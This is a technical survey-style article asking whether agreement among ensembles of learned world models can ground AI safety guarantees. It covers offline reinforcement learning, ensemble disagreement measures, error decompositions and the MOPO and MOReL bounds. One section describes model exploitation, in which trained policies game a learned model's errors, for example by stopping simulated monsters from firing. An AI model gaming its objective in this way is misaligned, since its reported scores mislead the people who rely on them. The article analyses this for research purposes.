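# Agreement among ensembles of learned world models as a basis for AI safety claims

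## World models, ensembles and the claim that agreement shows safety

In reinforcement learning, a world model is a learned function that predicts how an environment will change when an agent takes a particular action. Engineers use world models to let a robot or a program practise without touching the real environment. They often train several models, called members, on the same data to form an ensemble. When the members predict different outcomes, planning methods commonly treat the disagreement as a sign of ignorance and avoid plans where it occurs. This practice suggests a related claim, that the members are right when they agree, and so a plan they all predict to be harmless is harmless. The claim matters for AI safety because some researchers propose to base guarantees about AI systems on sets of world models.

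### A robot that learns to walk from a recording

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards how to act. For example, in *Offline Robotic World Model*, Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) used an ensemble trained on recorded data to teach ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with three motorised joints in each leg, to walk.

The *state* describes the situation at one moment. For ANYmal D it is 45 numbers: the body's velocity and rate of rotation, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the angle, speed and torque of every joint. The *action* is what the agent does next, here 12 target angles, one per joint, which go to the motors 50 times a second. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, here a neural network. After every step the agent receives a *reward*, which Li and colleagues calculate by adding up ten terms. The reward is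 higher when the robot matches the commanded speed and turning rate, and lower when it tilts or knocks a knee on the ground.

What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the expected return of a policy π is

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

where E stands for the average over chance events and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues set it to 0.99. A reward two seconds away (100 steps) then counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 percent.

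In the textbook setting, the agent learns all this by trial and error, so a heavy robot would fall many times. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent must find a good policy from a fixed set of recorded data, without further trials. For their hardware experiment, Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of walking, or 180,000 transitions from one state to the next, under a policy that already worked. The recording contains no falls or collisions. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) examined the team's public data file row by row. The file holds 200 seconds of simulated trotting, and none of its 10,000 rows marks a fall.

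### What a world model adds, and how policies exploit it

The term "world model" has a narrow and a broad sense. The survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the narrow sense to model-based reinforcement learning, where a world model consists of a learned transition function, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward predictor. In the broad sense, the term covers almost any general-purpose simulator, including video generators. The literature on ensembles mostly uses the narrow sense, often under the name "dynamics model".

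Training such a model is ordinary supervised learning. The network takes a recorded state and action and predicts the next state, and training adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to what the robot did. ANYmal's network takes the last 32 states and actions as input, because a single set of measurements omits much of the relevant information. To predict further ahead, one repeatedly feeds the network's output back in as input. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a *rollout*.

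*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using rollouts. A planner can compare candidate action sequences in the model before each move. A policy can learn from imagined experience and then run without the model. Or people can use the model to test a policy that came from elsewhere. ANYmal's policy learned from imagined experience. In each round of training, 4,096 imagined robots walked for 100 steps each, a total of 409,600 steps, which is more than twice the number of real steps in the hour of recording.

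An offline learner needs imagined experience because the recording shows only what followed from the old policy's actions. One family of methods does without a model and keeps the new policy close to the recorded behaviour. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) objected in the influential *MOPO* paper that this is too restrictive, since the recorded behaviour is usually not the best available and the new task may differ from the old one. A world model can predict the results of actions that nobody recorded. But its predictions get worse further from the data, and an offline learner gets no new experience to correct them.

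A policy can score well in a learned model by using the model's errors, which is called *model exploitation*. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) gives a standard example. They trained a model of a video game in which the player must dodge fireballs, then trained a player entirely inside the model. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. At the model's least random setting, the player averaged 2,086 steps inside the model but 193 in the real game, where random moves average 210. The monsters in that version of the model never fired. In other runs, the player found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed, neither of which works in the real game. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model more random, the player's score fell to 918 inside the model and rose to 1,092 in the real game.

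A policy can exploit a model's errors without any notion of cheating, because training compares many policies by their score in the model and keeps the best. A model that errs in both directions will underrate some policies and overrate others, and selecting for high scores favors the overrated ones. *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization* (2018), which introduced an early ensemble method, reports that the learned policy often exploited regions where the model had little training data. Li and colleagues saw the same thing with ANYmal when they put little or no weight on the ensemble's disagreement. Imagined rewards were high, but outside the model the robot collided with things or failed to walk.

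*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the idea a formal definition. Write J(π) for the return of a policy in the real environment and Ĵ(π) for its return in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π),

that is, if the model ranks some pair of policies the wrong way round. The paper then proves that such a pair almost always exists. If policies may change with the time step, the only exceptions are models that order all policies exactly as reality does, and the degenerate case in which every policy has the same return in reality or in the model. Whether training will find a reversed pair, and how much it will cost, are separate matters that the definition leaves open.

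### Ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

Training a neural network starts from random weights and goes through the data in random order, so two runs produce two different functions. Both fit the recorded data about equally well, but they need not agree on inputs the recording doesn't cover. Ensembles usually rely on this variation, training the same architecture on the same data from different random starts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), a companion study of the ANYmal ensemble, describes the standard method as training from different initialisations and data orderings.

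Implementations vary. Some researchers give each member its own random resample of the data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) trains 100 networks independently on the same dataset, then draws a smaller working set from them. Li and colleagues use five members and save more resources by having them share one recurrent network that processes the history, so only the final layers are separate.

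A member usually outputs a probability distribution rather than a single next state. In the common notation, which *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses, member i predicts a normal distribution with mean μᵢ(s, a) and covariance Σᵢ(s, a) for state s and action a. This lets the ensemble represent two kinds of uncertainty.

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment. For example, small bumps in the floor that ANYmal's sensors do not register will make the same step land in slightly different places, however much data is collected. Each member's covariance Σᵢ is meant to capture this uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The recording does not show how the robot moves once it has tipped forty degrees to one side, but more data would. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht,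 Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) treats differences between the members' predictions as the sign of epistemic uncertainty, which in the paper's account vanishes in the limit of infinite data.

*Disagreement*, or spread, is a number that summarizes those differences for one state and action. The simplest of several formulas for it is the standard deviation of the members' means. Agreement is low disagreement, so five members that all predict the same wide scatter of next states agree, even though none of them predicts a definite outcome. Planners use disagreement in various ways. For example, Li and colleagues subtract it from the reward, and Frauenknecht and colleagues cut a rollout short when disagreement passes a threshold.

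### Safety properties and why they call for a world model

A safety property is a statement about outcomes in the real environment. For ANYmal, it might be that the probability of the robot falling within 20 seconds under a given policy is at most one in a thousand. (Specialists in formal verification use the term more strictly, for statements that something bad never happens.) A high return does not establish such a property, because none of the ten terms in ANYmal's reward directly measures falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that walks perfectly for ten seconds, then falls and earns nothing more, loses less than 1 percent of its return.

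Some properties of a robot's policy can be verified without a world model. Analysing the network could in principle show that the policy never commands a joint to move beyond its mechanical range, because this property concerns only the network's inputs and outputs. Whether the robot stays upright also depends on what the joint commands do to a body on a floor. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that without a world model one can verify relations between inputs and outputs, but not between inputs and outcomes. They regard testing on the real system as too weak an alternative for dangerous systems, because testers can miss failures and because the results carry over only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test.

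Their position paper proposes a family of approaches called *guaranteed safe AI*, each with three components. A **world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A **verifier** produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the formal version, the specification assigns each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

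How far a guarantee "relative to the world model" applies to the real world depends on how accurate the model is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example. If a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then the policy should satisfy the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To use this bound, someone has to supply a value for ε. With an ε of one in a thousand and a two-second rollout of 100 steps, the bound is about 90 percent.

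World models differ in how much trust they deserve, and the paper ranks the ways of making one by how much safety each would give if it succeeded:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test by checking that it gives enough credence to particular human-made models |
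| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-made, after a full audit by human experts |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

ANYmal's network is a trained black-box simulator, so it is at Level 1. Five such networks are still black boxes, and the scale has no separate level for ensembles.

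The definition does, however, allow a set of world models or a distribution over them, and in the formal version a single model may return a set of probability distributions for the next state. Dalrymple and colleagues want this room for uncertainty partly because many machine learning methods are "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations". If the model contains a set of possible behaviours, for example of the humans around the system, the verifier has to check the specification against every one. An ensemble looks like an easy way to get such a set. Many systems already have one, a computer can run a plan through all its members in moments, and their disagreement looks like a measure of the missing ε.

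### The argument from agreement

Let a plan be either a fixed sequence of actions or a policy that the agent will follow from a known starting state. The inference from agreement to safety then runs:

1. The members agree about what the plan leads to.
2. Where the members agree, their error is small.
3. This holds at the states the plan visits and over its whole length.
4. One can read the safety property off the predicted states, and they show that it holds.

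Therefore the plan has the property in reality.

Anyone with the five ANYmal ensemble members can check Premise 1 without the robot, by starting them all from the same state, running the plan through each and comparing the results.

Only premise 2 links agreement among the models' predictions to the behaviour of the real system. Users of ensembles tend to adopt it as a working assumption, sometimes explicitly. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which applies ensembles to games with several players, bases its measure of uncertainty on the stated assumption that members predict different rewards where the data provide little information and similar rewards where they provide enough. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that disagreement indicates error provided that the networks have enough capacity to represent the environment.

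Premise 3 extends the claim from single predictions to a whole course of events. A two-second plan for ANYmal takes 100 predictions, each starting from the one before. An optimiser has usually picked the plan for its score in these same models.

Premise 4 concerns how numbers are turned into a verdict. None of the 45 numbers in ANYmal's state is labelled "fallen". A second network predicts foot contacts and the end of an episode, and Singh points out that a fall inside the model is whatever this network predicts to be one.

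## What disagreement between ensemble members measures

Premise 2 of the argument from agreement is that the members' error is small where they agree. Researchers measure agreement with a number computed from the members' predictions alone. They use several formulas for this number, and some include more than disagreement.

### The formulas in use

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six measures. One is the largest pairwise difference. With μᵢ again standing for the mean that member i predicts, it is

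max over i, j of ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖,

the distance between the two mean predictions that lie furthest apart.

The ensemble standard deviation treats the members as one combined distribution in which each has equal weight. For a single coordinate of the state, write σᵢ² for the variance that member i predicts, μ̄ for the average of the means and M for the number of members. The combined variance is then

(1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

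and the ensemble standard deviation is its square root. The first term averages the randomness that the members predict, and the second is the spread of their means. Sharma and Precup (2026), in *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure*, use the same sum in matrix form, with the first term standing for aleatoric and the second for epistemic uncertainty.

Adding the two terms can hide how closely the members agree. Suppose five members predict the speed of one of ANYmal's joints as 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 radians per second, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first term is 0.25 and the second is 0.004, so the ensemble standard deviation is about 0.504. Almost all of it comes from the noise that all five members predict. The standard deviation of the five means alone is 0.063.

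Other measures compare whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, and it is zero only if the two are the same. The version that Lu and colleagues tested picks one member at random and calculates its divergence from the combined distribution of the others. Divergence measures a gap between means relative to the predicted noise. If two members have means 0.2 apart, the divergence is 0.08 when both predict a standard deviation of 0.5, and 8 when both predict 0.05.

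The uncertainty penalty in the *MOPO* paper is the size of the largest covariance that any ensemble member predicts. It does not measure how much the members differ, so five identical copies of a network would produce the same penalty as one copy.

### Quantities that resemble disagreement

A single network can predict a variance as well as a mean. Training fits this variance to the scatter of recorded outcomes around the mean. In a noisy environment the scatter is largely noise, but in a deterministic simulator it is entirely model error, so the predicted variance can be a useful warning signal. On a standard benchmark of simulated robots, Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024) obtained better policies with one network that predicts the state coordinate by coordinate than with ensembles (*Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

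Disagreement compares the members' outputs, whereas distance from the training data depends only on the inputs, so a distance measure flags an unusual state whether or not the model predicts it correctly. Lu and colleagues found that the better ensemble measures follow the model's error more closely than distance, and that they can assign high certainty to inputs far from the data. That certainty is an advantage when the members extrapolate correctly, but the planner gets no warning when they all extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

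A calibrated interval contains the true value at a stated frequency, such as 90 percent of the time. Conformal prediction, a method that sets the width of such intervals from errors on held-out data, guarantees this frequency for any underlying model, as Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman note in *Position* (2025). A spread of 0.063 has no stated frequency, and turning it into a calibrated interval requires measured errors.

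A Bayesian posterior assigns each candidate model a probability based on its prior probability and how well it explains the data. An ensemble gives equal weight to a few well-fitting models that an optimiser happened to find. Nothing in the training makes these models representative of a posterior, though one can treat them as rough samples from it. Even an exact posterior covers only candidates with nonzero prior probability.

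### Error, spread and the difference between them

The exact relation between spread and error has been known since Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for networks that predict a number. Let y be the true value, f₁ to f_M the members' predictions and f̄ their average. Each member's error splits into two parts:

fᵢ − y = (f̄ − y) + (fᵢ − f̄)

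Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

(1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)² + 2(f̄ − y) · (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄).

The last term is zero, because deviations from an average sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the identity

(f̄ − y)² = (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/M) Σ (fᵢ − f̄)².

The squared error of the ensemble's average prediction equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their predictions. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) derives this identity for weighted averages and notes that this form of it holds only for squared error.

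If the foot slips in the earlier example and the true joint speed is 5, the five members' errors are 3.1, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 2.9, and their average squared error is 9.004. Subtracting the spread of 0.004 leaves 9.000, the squared error of the ensemble's mean prediction of 2. If the true speed had been 2, the average squared error would have been 0.004 and the ensemble's error zero. The spread is 0.004 in both cases because its formula does not include the true speed, y.

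The identity implies that when members disagree strongly, their average error is high. The ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, so the members' average squared error is always at least as large as their spread. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that low spread does not imply low error, because strongly biased networks compute very similar functions and agree even on inputs outside the training set.

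Their application relied only on the valid inference, from disagreement to error. They trained five networks to reproduce a square wave. At each step they drew 800 random inputs and added to the training data the true value at the input where the networks disagreed most. The networks learned considerably better this way than from randomly chosen examples. If all five networks make the same mistake at an input, this procedure is slow to select it, which makes training somewhat less efficient. When someone infers safety from agreement, a shared mistake like this makes the conclusion false.

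The identity also means that, for a given average member error, an ensemble whose members agree more has a *larger* error. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote "We want the networks to disagree!" because errors in different directions partly cancel in the average. Agreement is reassuring only if one already has reason to think the individual members are accurate.

### Shared and individual error

To see what the spread leaves out, write each member's error as

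fᵢ − y = b + dᵢ.

Here b is the shared part, the average error of all the networks that the training procedure could have produced from this recording. The individual part dᵢ is the amount by which member i departs from that average. When one subtracts the ensemble's mean from a member's prediction, b cancels:

fᵢ − f̄ = dᵢ − d̄

where d̄ is the average of the individual parts. The spread is therefore the same whether b is 0 or 3.

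Suppose the members come from independent training runs and the individual parts have variance v. On average, a member's squared error is then b² + v, the squared error of the ensemble's mean is b² + v/M, and the spread is v(M − 1)/M. With five members, multiplying the spread by 5/4 gives an estimate of v, which is 0.005 in the example. More members make this estimate more precise and shrink v/M, but they don't change b², so a thousand networks trained like the first five would still predict a joint speed of about 2.

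This is the bias-variance decomposition of error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) shows that Krogh and Vedelsby's identity is the same decomposition applied to a finite set of models instead of all possible training sets.

Which errors the members share depends on what varies between them. Jiménez and colleagues distinguish several sources of error. Even the best function that the architecture can represent may differ from the truth. Limited data and regularisation (techniques that keep a network from fitting noise) pull the typical trained network away from that best function. A different recording of the same length would have produced different networks, as would a different random start on the same recording. If all members train on one recording, only the random start varies, so the error from every other source goes into the shared error b, including the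 effect of peculiarities in that hour of walking.

Jiménez and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, with almost no noise, and is smooth but noisy on the right. An ensemble of ten networks failed to reproduce the oscillations. Its spread on the left was still low, and the noise it predicted there was too high, because training had fitted the systematic error as if it were noise. They then trained networks on repeated fresh samples of the data, with several random starts each, to measure how much predictions really vary. The ensemble's spread was smaller than this variation, even before counting bias. It was still too small when each member was trained on its own resample of the data. They recommend treating such uncertainty estimates as lower bounds in safety-critical applications.

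An advantage of the ensemble standard deviation is that it includes the inflated noise estimate, so it can reveal a shared error even when the means agree. But training can inflate the predicted noise only where the recording contains outcomes that contradict the mean prediction, so this signal is absent in unrecorded situations.

A reply, *Can we trust our models?* (2026), agrees that the spread of a calibrated model cannot encode bias, but argues that such a model can still be trusted locally. It measures bias by averaging over all inputs that receive the same prediction, instead of comparing the prediction with the truth at each input. Its argument is useful only to people who can show that their model is calibrated, which requires observed outcomes as well as the members' predictions.

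### Where the spread comes from

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed *deep ensembles*, the standard method of training several networks from different random starts. In 2019, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan suggested that the method works well because networks from separate starts reach distinct solutions, whereas methods that vary the weights around one trained network mostly stay near a single solution.

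*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found that, in small language models, changing both the initialization and the order of the data produced only about 4 percent more spread than changing the initialization alone. By the paper's fitted formula, members that share the first half of their training have about 63 percent less spread than independent runs. Resampling the data for each member also adds spread, because a sample drawn with replacement omits on average about 37 percent of the recorded transitions.

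Engineers can also reward ensemble members for differing. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did this, the spread increased at every model size, but the individual models became worse, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. The spread therefore depends on training choices as well as gaps in the data.

Spread usually grows away from the data because training pulls all members towards the same values at the recorded points. Elsewhere the random initialization has more influence and the predictions can diverge, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will. For example, suppose the true relation is y = x² and every member is a straight line fitted by least squares to many evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. There is only one best line, y = x − 1/6, and every successful training run finds it, so the spread is zero everywhere. At x = 3, all members predict 2.83, while the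 true value is 9.

Neural networks are more flexible than straight lines, but members of a neural network ensemble can also extrapolate alike. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) analysed a simplified network whose first layer consists of fixed random features, so that training adjusts only the output weights. Each member has more features than data points and can fit the data exactly. They proved that the average of infinitely many members equals the prediction of a single, infinitely wide model. The spread at an input is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's, which measures how much the prediction would change if the network were larger.

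If the random features follow a normal distribution, the spread at an input x has a simple form:

spread(x) = r²(x) · ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

Here N is the number of data points and ‖h‖² measures the complexity of the infinitely wide model. The factor r²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of unknown functions. It is zero at the data points and typically grows with distance from them, so in this case the spread behaves as its users hope. For features closer to those of real networks, the spread is no longer proportional to the posterior variance. With six data points and 200 features of a common type, Dern and colleagues found that the two differed substantially across the input range.

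Even in the favorable case, the spread can shrink while the error of the average prediction stays the same. With six data points, going from 200 features to 2,000 divides the spread by about ten, but the average prediction remains that of the infinitely wide model.

### Spread in larger and larger language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how spread changes with size in real networks, using language models. These predict the next token (a word or part of a word) instead of the next state of an environment, but they come in a far wider range of sizes than world models. The study covers 72 comparisons of public models, with up to 671 billion parameters per member, plus a family of small models the team trained. In some ensembles, the members differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and data order. Others pair different generations of a model. The team took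 the test text from an August 2026 web crawl to limit overlap with the training data.

The error measure is the *loss*, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the token that actually follows. Part of it is irreducible, because text is not fully predictable. The rest splits much as squared error does:

members' average reducible loss = spread + ensemble's reducible loss

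The ensemble here averages its members' log-probabilities, and the spread is the average divergence of the ensemble's prediction from each member's. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the spread the visible part of the loss and the rest the invisible part, which includes errors that members share. The table shows the smallest and largest ensembles in three families whose members differ only in their seeds. Losses are in nats (natural-logarithm units) per byte of text, and the spread is corrected for the number of members.

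| Family | Parameters per member | Members | Average loss | Spread | Visible share of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 6 | 0.915 | 0.047 | 8.1% |
| Pythia | 405 million | 8 | 0.588 | 0.030 | 11.7% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 7 million | 3 | 1.064 | 0.038 | 5.3% |
| DataDecide (C4) | 1.28 billion | 3 | 0.510 | 0.021 | 11.8% |
| Delphi | 447 million | 3 | 0.665 | 0.031 | 9.3% |
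| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 3 | 0.446 | 0.016 | 14.4% |

Across all the seed ensembles, about 5 to 15 percent of the reducible loss showed up as disagreement. Even these figures may be too high, because they assume an irreducible loss of 0.334, the lowest loss any tested model reached on the same text. If the true value is lower, the percentages are smaller.

Spread falls slowly with model size, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is now the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. A tenfold larger model has 17 to 37 percent less spread. The invisible part falls faster, by 32 to 53 percent, so the visible share rises. After an early phase, more training data had little effect on the spread of the team's own models, although in the textbook account epistemic uncertainty vanishes with enough data. Spread was higher, sometimes several times higher, on specialised material such as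 chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, which fits the usual pattern of spread growing as inputs move away from familiar data.

By this measure, spread remains meaningful as language models grow. The fits extrapolate to a visible share of 13 to 33 percent at a trillion parameters, depending on the model family, so most of the error would still be invisible at that size. The rise in visible share with model size depends on the estimate of irreducible loss, which the study places between 0.26 and 0.33. If that loss were below roughly 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, the visible share in the public models would fall with size instead.

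The changing share also makes it hard to set a fixed limit on acceptable disagreement. The members' average reducible loss is 19 times their spread in the smallest DataDecide ensemble and 7 times their spread in the largest Delphi ensemble. A threshold tuned on one model therefore allows a different amount of error in another.

It is uncertain whether world models follow the same trend. Language models train on far more text than they could fit exactly, and the larger Delphi models also trained on more text. In the setting Dern and colleagues study, where the data are fixed and every member fits them exactly, the visible share falls towards zero as the members grow, unless the infinitely wide model is right. An offline world model also trains on a fixed recording. If engineers enlarge its networks until they fit that recording almost perfectly, the members may agree more closely without becoming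 more accurate.

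## Pessimistic planning and the lower bound on return

In 2020, two papers on offline reinforcement learning proved that a planner can put a lower bound on a policy's real return without running the policy in the real environment. *MOPO* (Yu et al., 2020) proved this for a planner that subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model may be wrong. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020) proved a similar result for a planner that treats unfamiliar situations as dead ends. Both proofs require an upper limit on the model's true error. Neither implementation has such a limit, and MOReL's implementation uses agreement between ensemble members instead.

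### How an error in the model becomes an error in the return

MOPO's proof compares a policy's return in the model, Ĵ(π), with its return in reality, J(π), using the same reward function for both. Imagine a run that follows the model for the first j steps and reality from then on, and call its expected return Wⱼ. W₀ is J(π), and Wⱼ approaches Ĵ(π) as j grows. The gap between the two returns is therefore a sum of small changes:

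Ĵ(π) − J(π) = (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + (W₃ − W₂) + …

Each bracket compares two runs that differ in a single step, which is imagined in one and real in the other. The effect of that step depends on where it leads. Let V(s) be the expected real return from state s onwards under π, and let G(s, a) be the average of V over the model's next states minus the average of V over the real next states. Then

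Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ · E[ G(s₀, a₀) + γG(s₁, a₁) + γ²G(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where the states and actions come from rollouts in the model. Yu and colleagues call this the telescoping lemma. The equation is exact, and a computer can generate the rollouts. But G depends on the real next states and on V, and an offline learner knows neither.

The next step replaces G with an upper bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.99. The *total variation distance* D between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If D is 0.01, no event is more than one percentage point likelier under one distribution than under the other. The two averages of V can then differ by at most 100 times D:

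|G(s, a)| ≤ D(s, a) / (1 − γ)

Here D(s, a) is the distance between the model's distribution of next states and the real one. (If rewards range from −1 to 1, V has twice the range and the bound needs a factor of 2, which the paper omits.)

An *admissible error estimator* is a function u(s, a) that is never smaller than D(s, a), at any state and action. Given such a function, MOPO trains the policy in the model on the penalised reward

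r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), with λ = γ/(1 − γ).

J̃(π) denotes the return in the model under this reward. The two formulas above imply that J(π) ≥ J̃(π) for every policy, including the one an optimiser finds by maximising J̃. With an admissible u, model exploitation therefore cannot make J̃ exceed the real return.

The main theorem concerns how good the winner is. Let U(π) be the discounted sum of u along the model rollouts of π. If π̂ has the highest J̃, then for every policy π

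J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

The proof that J(π̂) is at least J(π) − 2λU(π) has three steps. First, J(π̂) is at least J̃(π̂), because J̃ is a lower bound on J. Second, J̃(π̂) is at least J̃(π), because π̂ has the highest J̃. Third, J̃(π) is at least J(π) − 2λU(π), because the model can underestimate π's return by up to λU(π) and the penalty subtracts another λU(π). U should be small for the policy that produced the recording, so Yu and colleagues expect the new policy to do at least about as well as the old one.

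### What the constants demand

With a discount factor of 0.99, λ is 99. An error of 0.01 in total variation adds a penalty of 0.99 per step, while the maximum reward per step is 1. A policy that receives the full reward at every step has a return of 100 in the model. If u is 0.01 throughout, its penalised return is 1. The theorem subtracts the penalty twice, a total of 198, so it guarantees nothing in this case. To keep the penalty to 10 of the 100 points, u has to average about 0.001.

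These errors are very small. Suppose the model predicts the speed of one of ANYmal's joints with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians per second, and the real scatter is the same. An error of 0.0125 radians per second in the predicted mean then gives a total variation distance of 0.01. In a simulator without randomness, the real next state is a single point, so any normal distribution is at the maximum distance of 1 from it, however close its mean. An admissible u would then be 1 everywhere, and the penalty would be 99 at every step.

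Yu and colleagues also derive a version that measures distance by how far apart the predicted and real states are, so close predictions get small penalties. This version assumes a limit on how steeply V changes from one state to the next, which they consider generally impossible to verify in offline learning. For a walking robot, V is probably steepest near a fall, where a slight difference in tilt can decide whether the robot stays up.

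The large constant is typical of such results. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces them to the "simulation lemma", proved by Kearns and Singh in 2002, in which the error in the return grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). Part of the constant is slack. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 forever, but in reality every step carries a 1 percent risk of a fall, after which the reward is zero. The real return is then about 50, but the penalised return is 1. The bound is too low because it assigns the state before each fall a value of 100, when the real value is 50. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) derives a tight bound that grows less than proportionally with the error in the dynamics. In this example, however, an error of 0.01 halves the real return, and a tight bound cannot remove that loss.

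### Known and unknown regions

MOReL uses a hard threshold instead of a gradual penalty. A state-action pair is *known* if the total variation distance there can be guaranteed to be at most some small number α, and *unknown* otherwise. The model may be right in the unknown region, but MOReL does not use it there because its accuracy is not guaranteed.

The planner then works in a modified copy of the learned model. The copy behaves like the original in the known region, but every unknown state-action pair leads to an extra state called HALT. The policy can never leave HALT and receives the lowest possible reward there at every step.

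The proof pairs a run in the model with a run under the real dynamics and keeps the two identical for as long as possible. In the known region they separate with probability at most α per step, so the chance that they have separated by step t is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. If rewards lie between −R and R, the return in the pessimistic model exceeds the real return by at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

plus a term for errors in the distribution of starting states. For R = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and α = 0.01, this margin is 198. All possible returns lie between −100 and 100, so the bound is again almost empty. With α = 0.001 the margin is about 20.

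Caution can also reduce the return, because MOReL cannot find a good policy that relies on the unknown region. In the theorem, this loss depends on how soon the best policy would enter that region. If it does so after 100 steps, the corresponding term is 73 points. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no offline method can improve on their bound by more than a logarithmic factor, so a better algorithm cannot generally make up for gaps in the recording.

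### Where the code departs from the proofs

Nobody can compute D(s, a) from a recording alone, so both papers replace it with something measurable.

| | In the proof | In the code |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO: penalty | An upper bound on the model's true error | The largest standard deviation that any member predicts |
| MOPO: λ | 99, for rewards from 0 to 1 and γ = 0.99 | 0.5 to 5 on the standard benchmark |
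| MOPO: rollouts | Unlimited length | 1 or 5 steps, from recorded states |
| MOReL: known region | Error guaranteed to be at most α | Largest difference between any two of four models is below a threshold |
| MOReL: unknown region | Lowest reward forever | The rollout ends with a large negative reward |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees". They treat λ as a setting to tune, which should be larger if the estimator understates the true error. The values in the two columns multiply different quantities, so the comparison does not show that 5 is too small by a factor of 20. But the values in the code come from a search, not from the theorem. For most datasets, the team tried 1 and 5 for both λ and the rollout length, and reported the best final score. Kidambi and colleagues also chose settings by running policies in the real environment, although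 they did not train on those runs. A true offline learner has no such runs to use when choosing settings.

In MOReL's code, the threshold is the average disagreement on the recorded data plus a tuned multiple of its standard deviation. This turns premise 2 of the argument from agreement into a rule that the planner relies on the members where they agree. In the earlier example, five members predict joint speeds between 1.9 and 2.1 radians per second. Their largest pairwise difference is 0.2, so any higher threshold classifies the situation as known, even if the foot slips and the true speed is 5.

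MOPO's code does not apply this rule, although later publications often describe its penalty as a measure of disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that methods like MOPO typically estimate uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, and *UNIQ* (2026) attributes a disagreement penalty to MOPO. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* cites Yu and colleagues for a penalty based on the range of the members' predictions. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (He, 2023) give the correct formula. Readers who rely on the mistaken descriptions may take MOPO's results as evidence about agreement.

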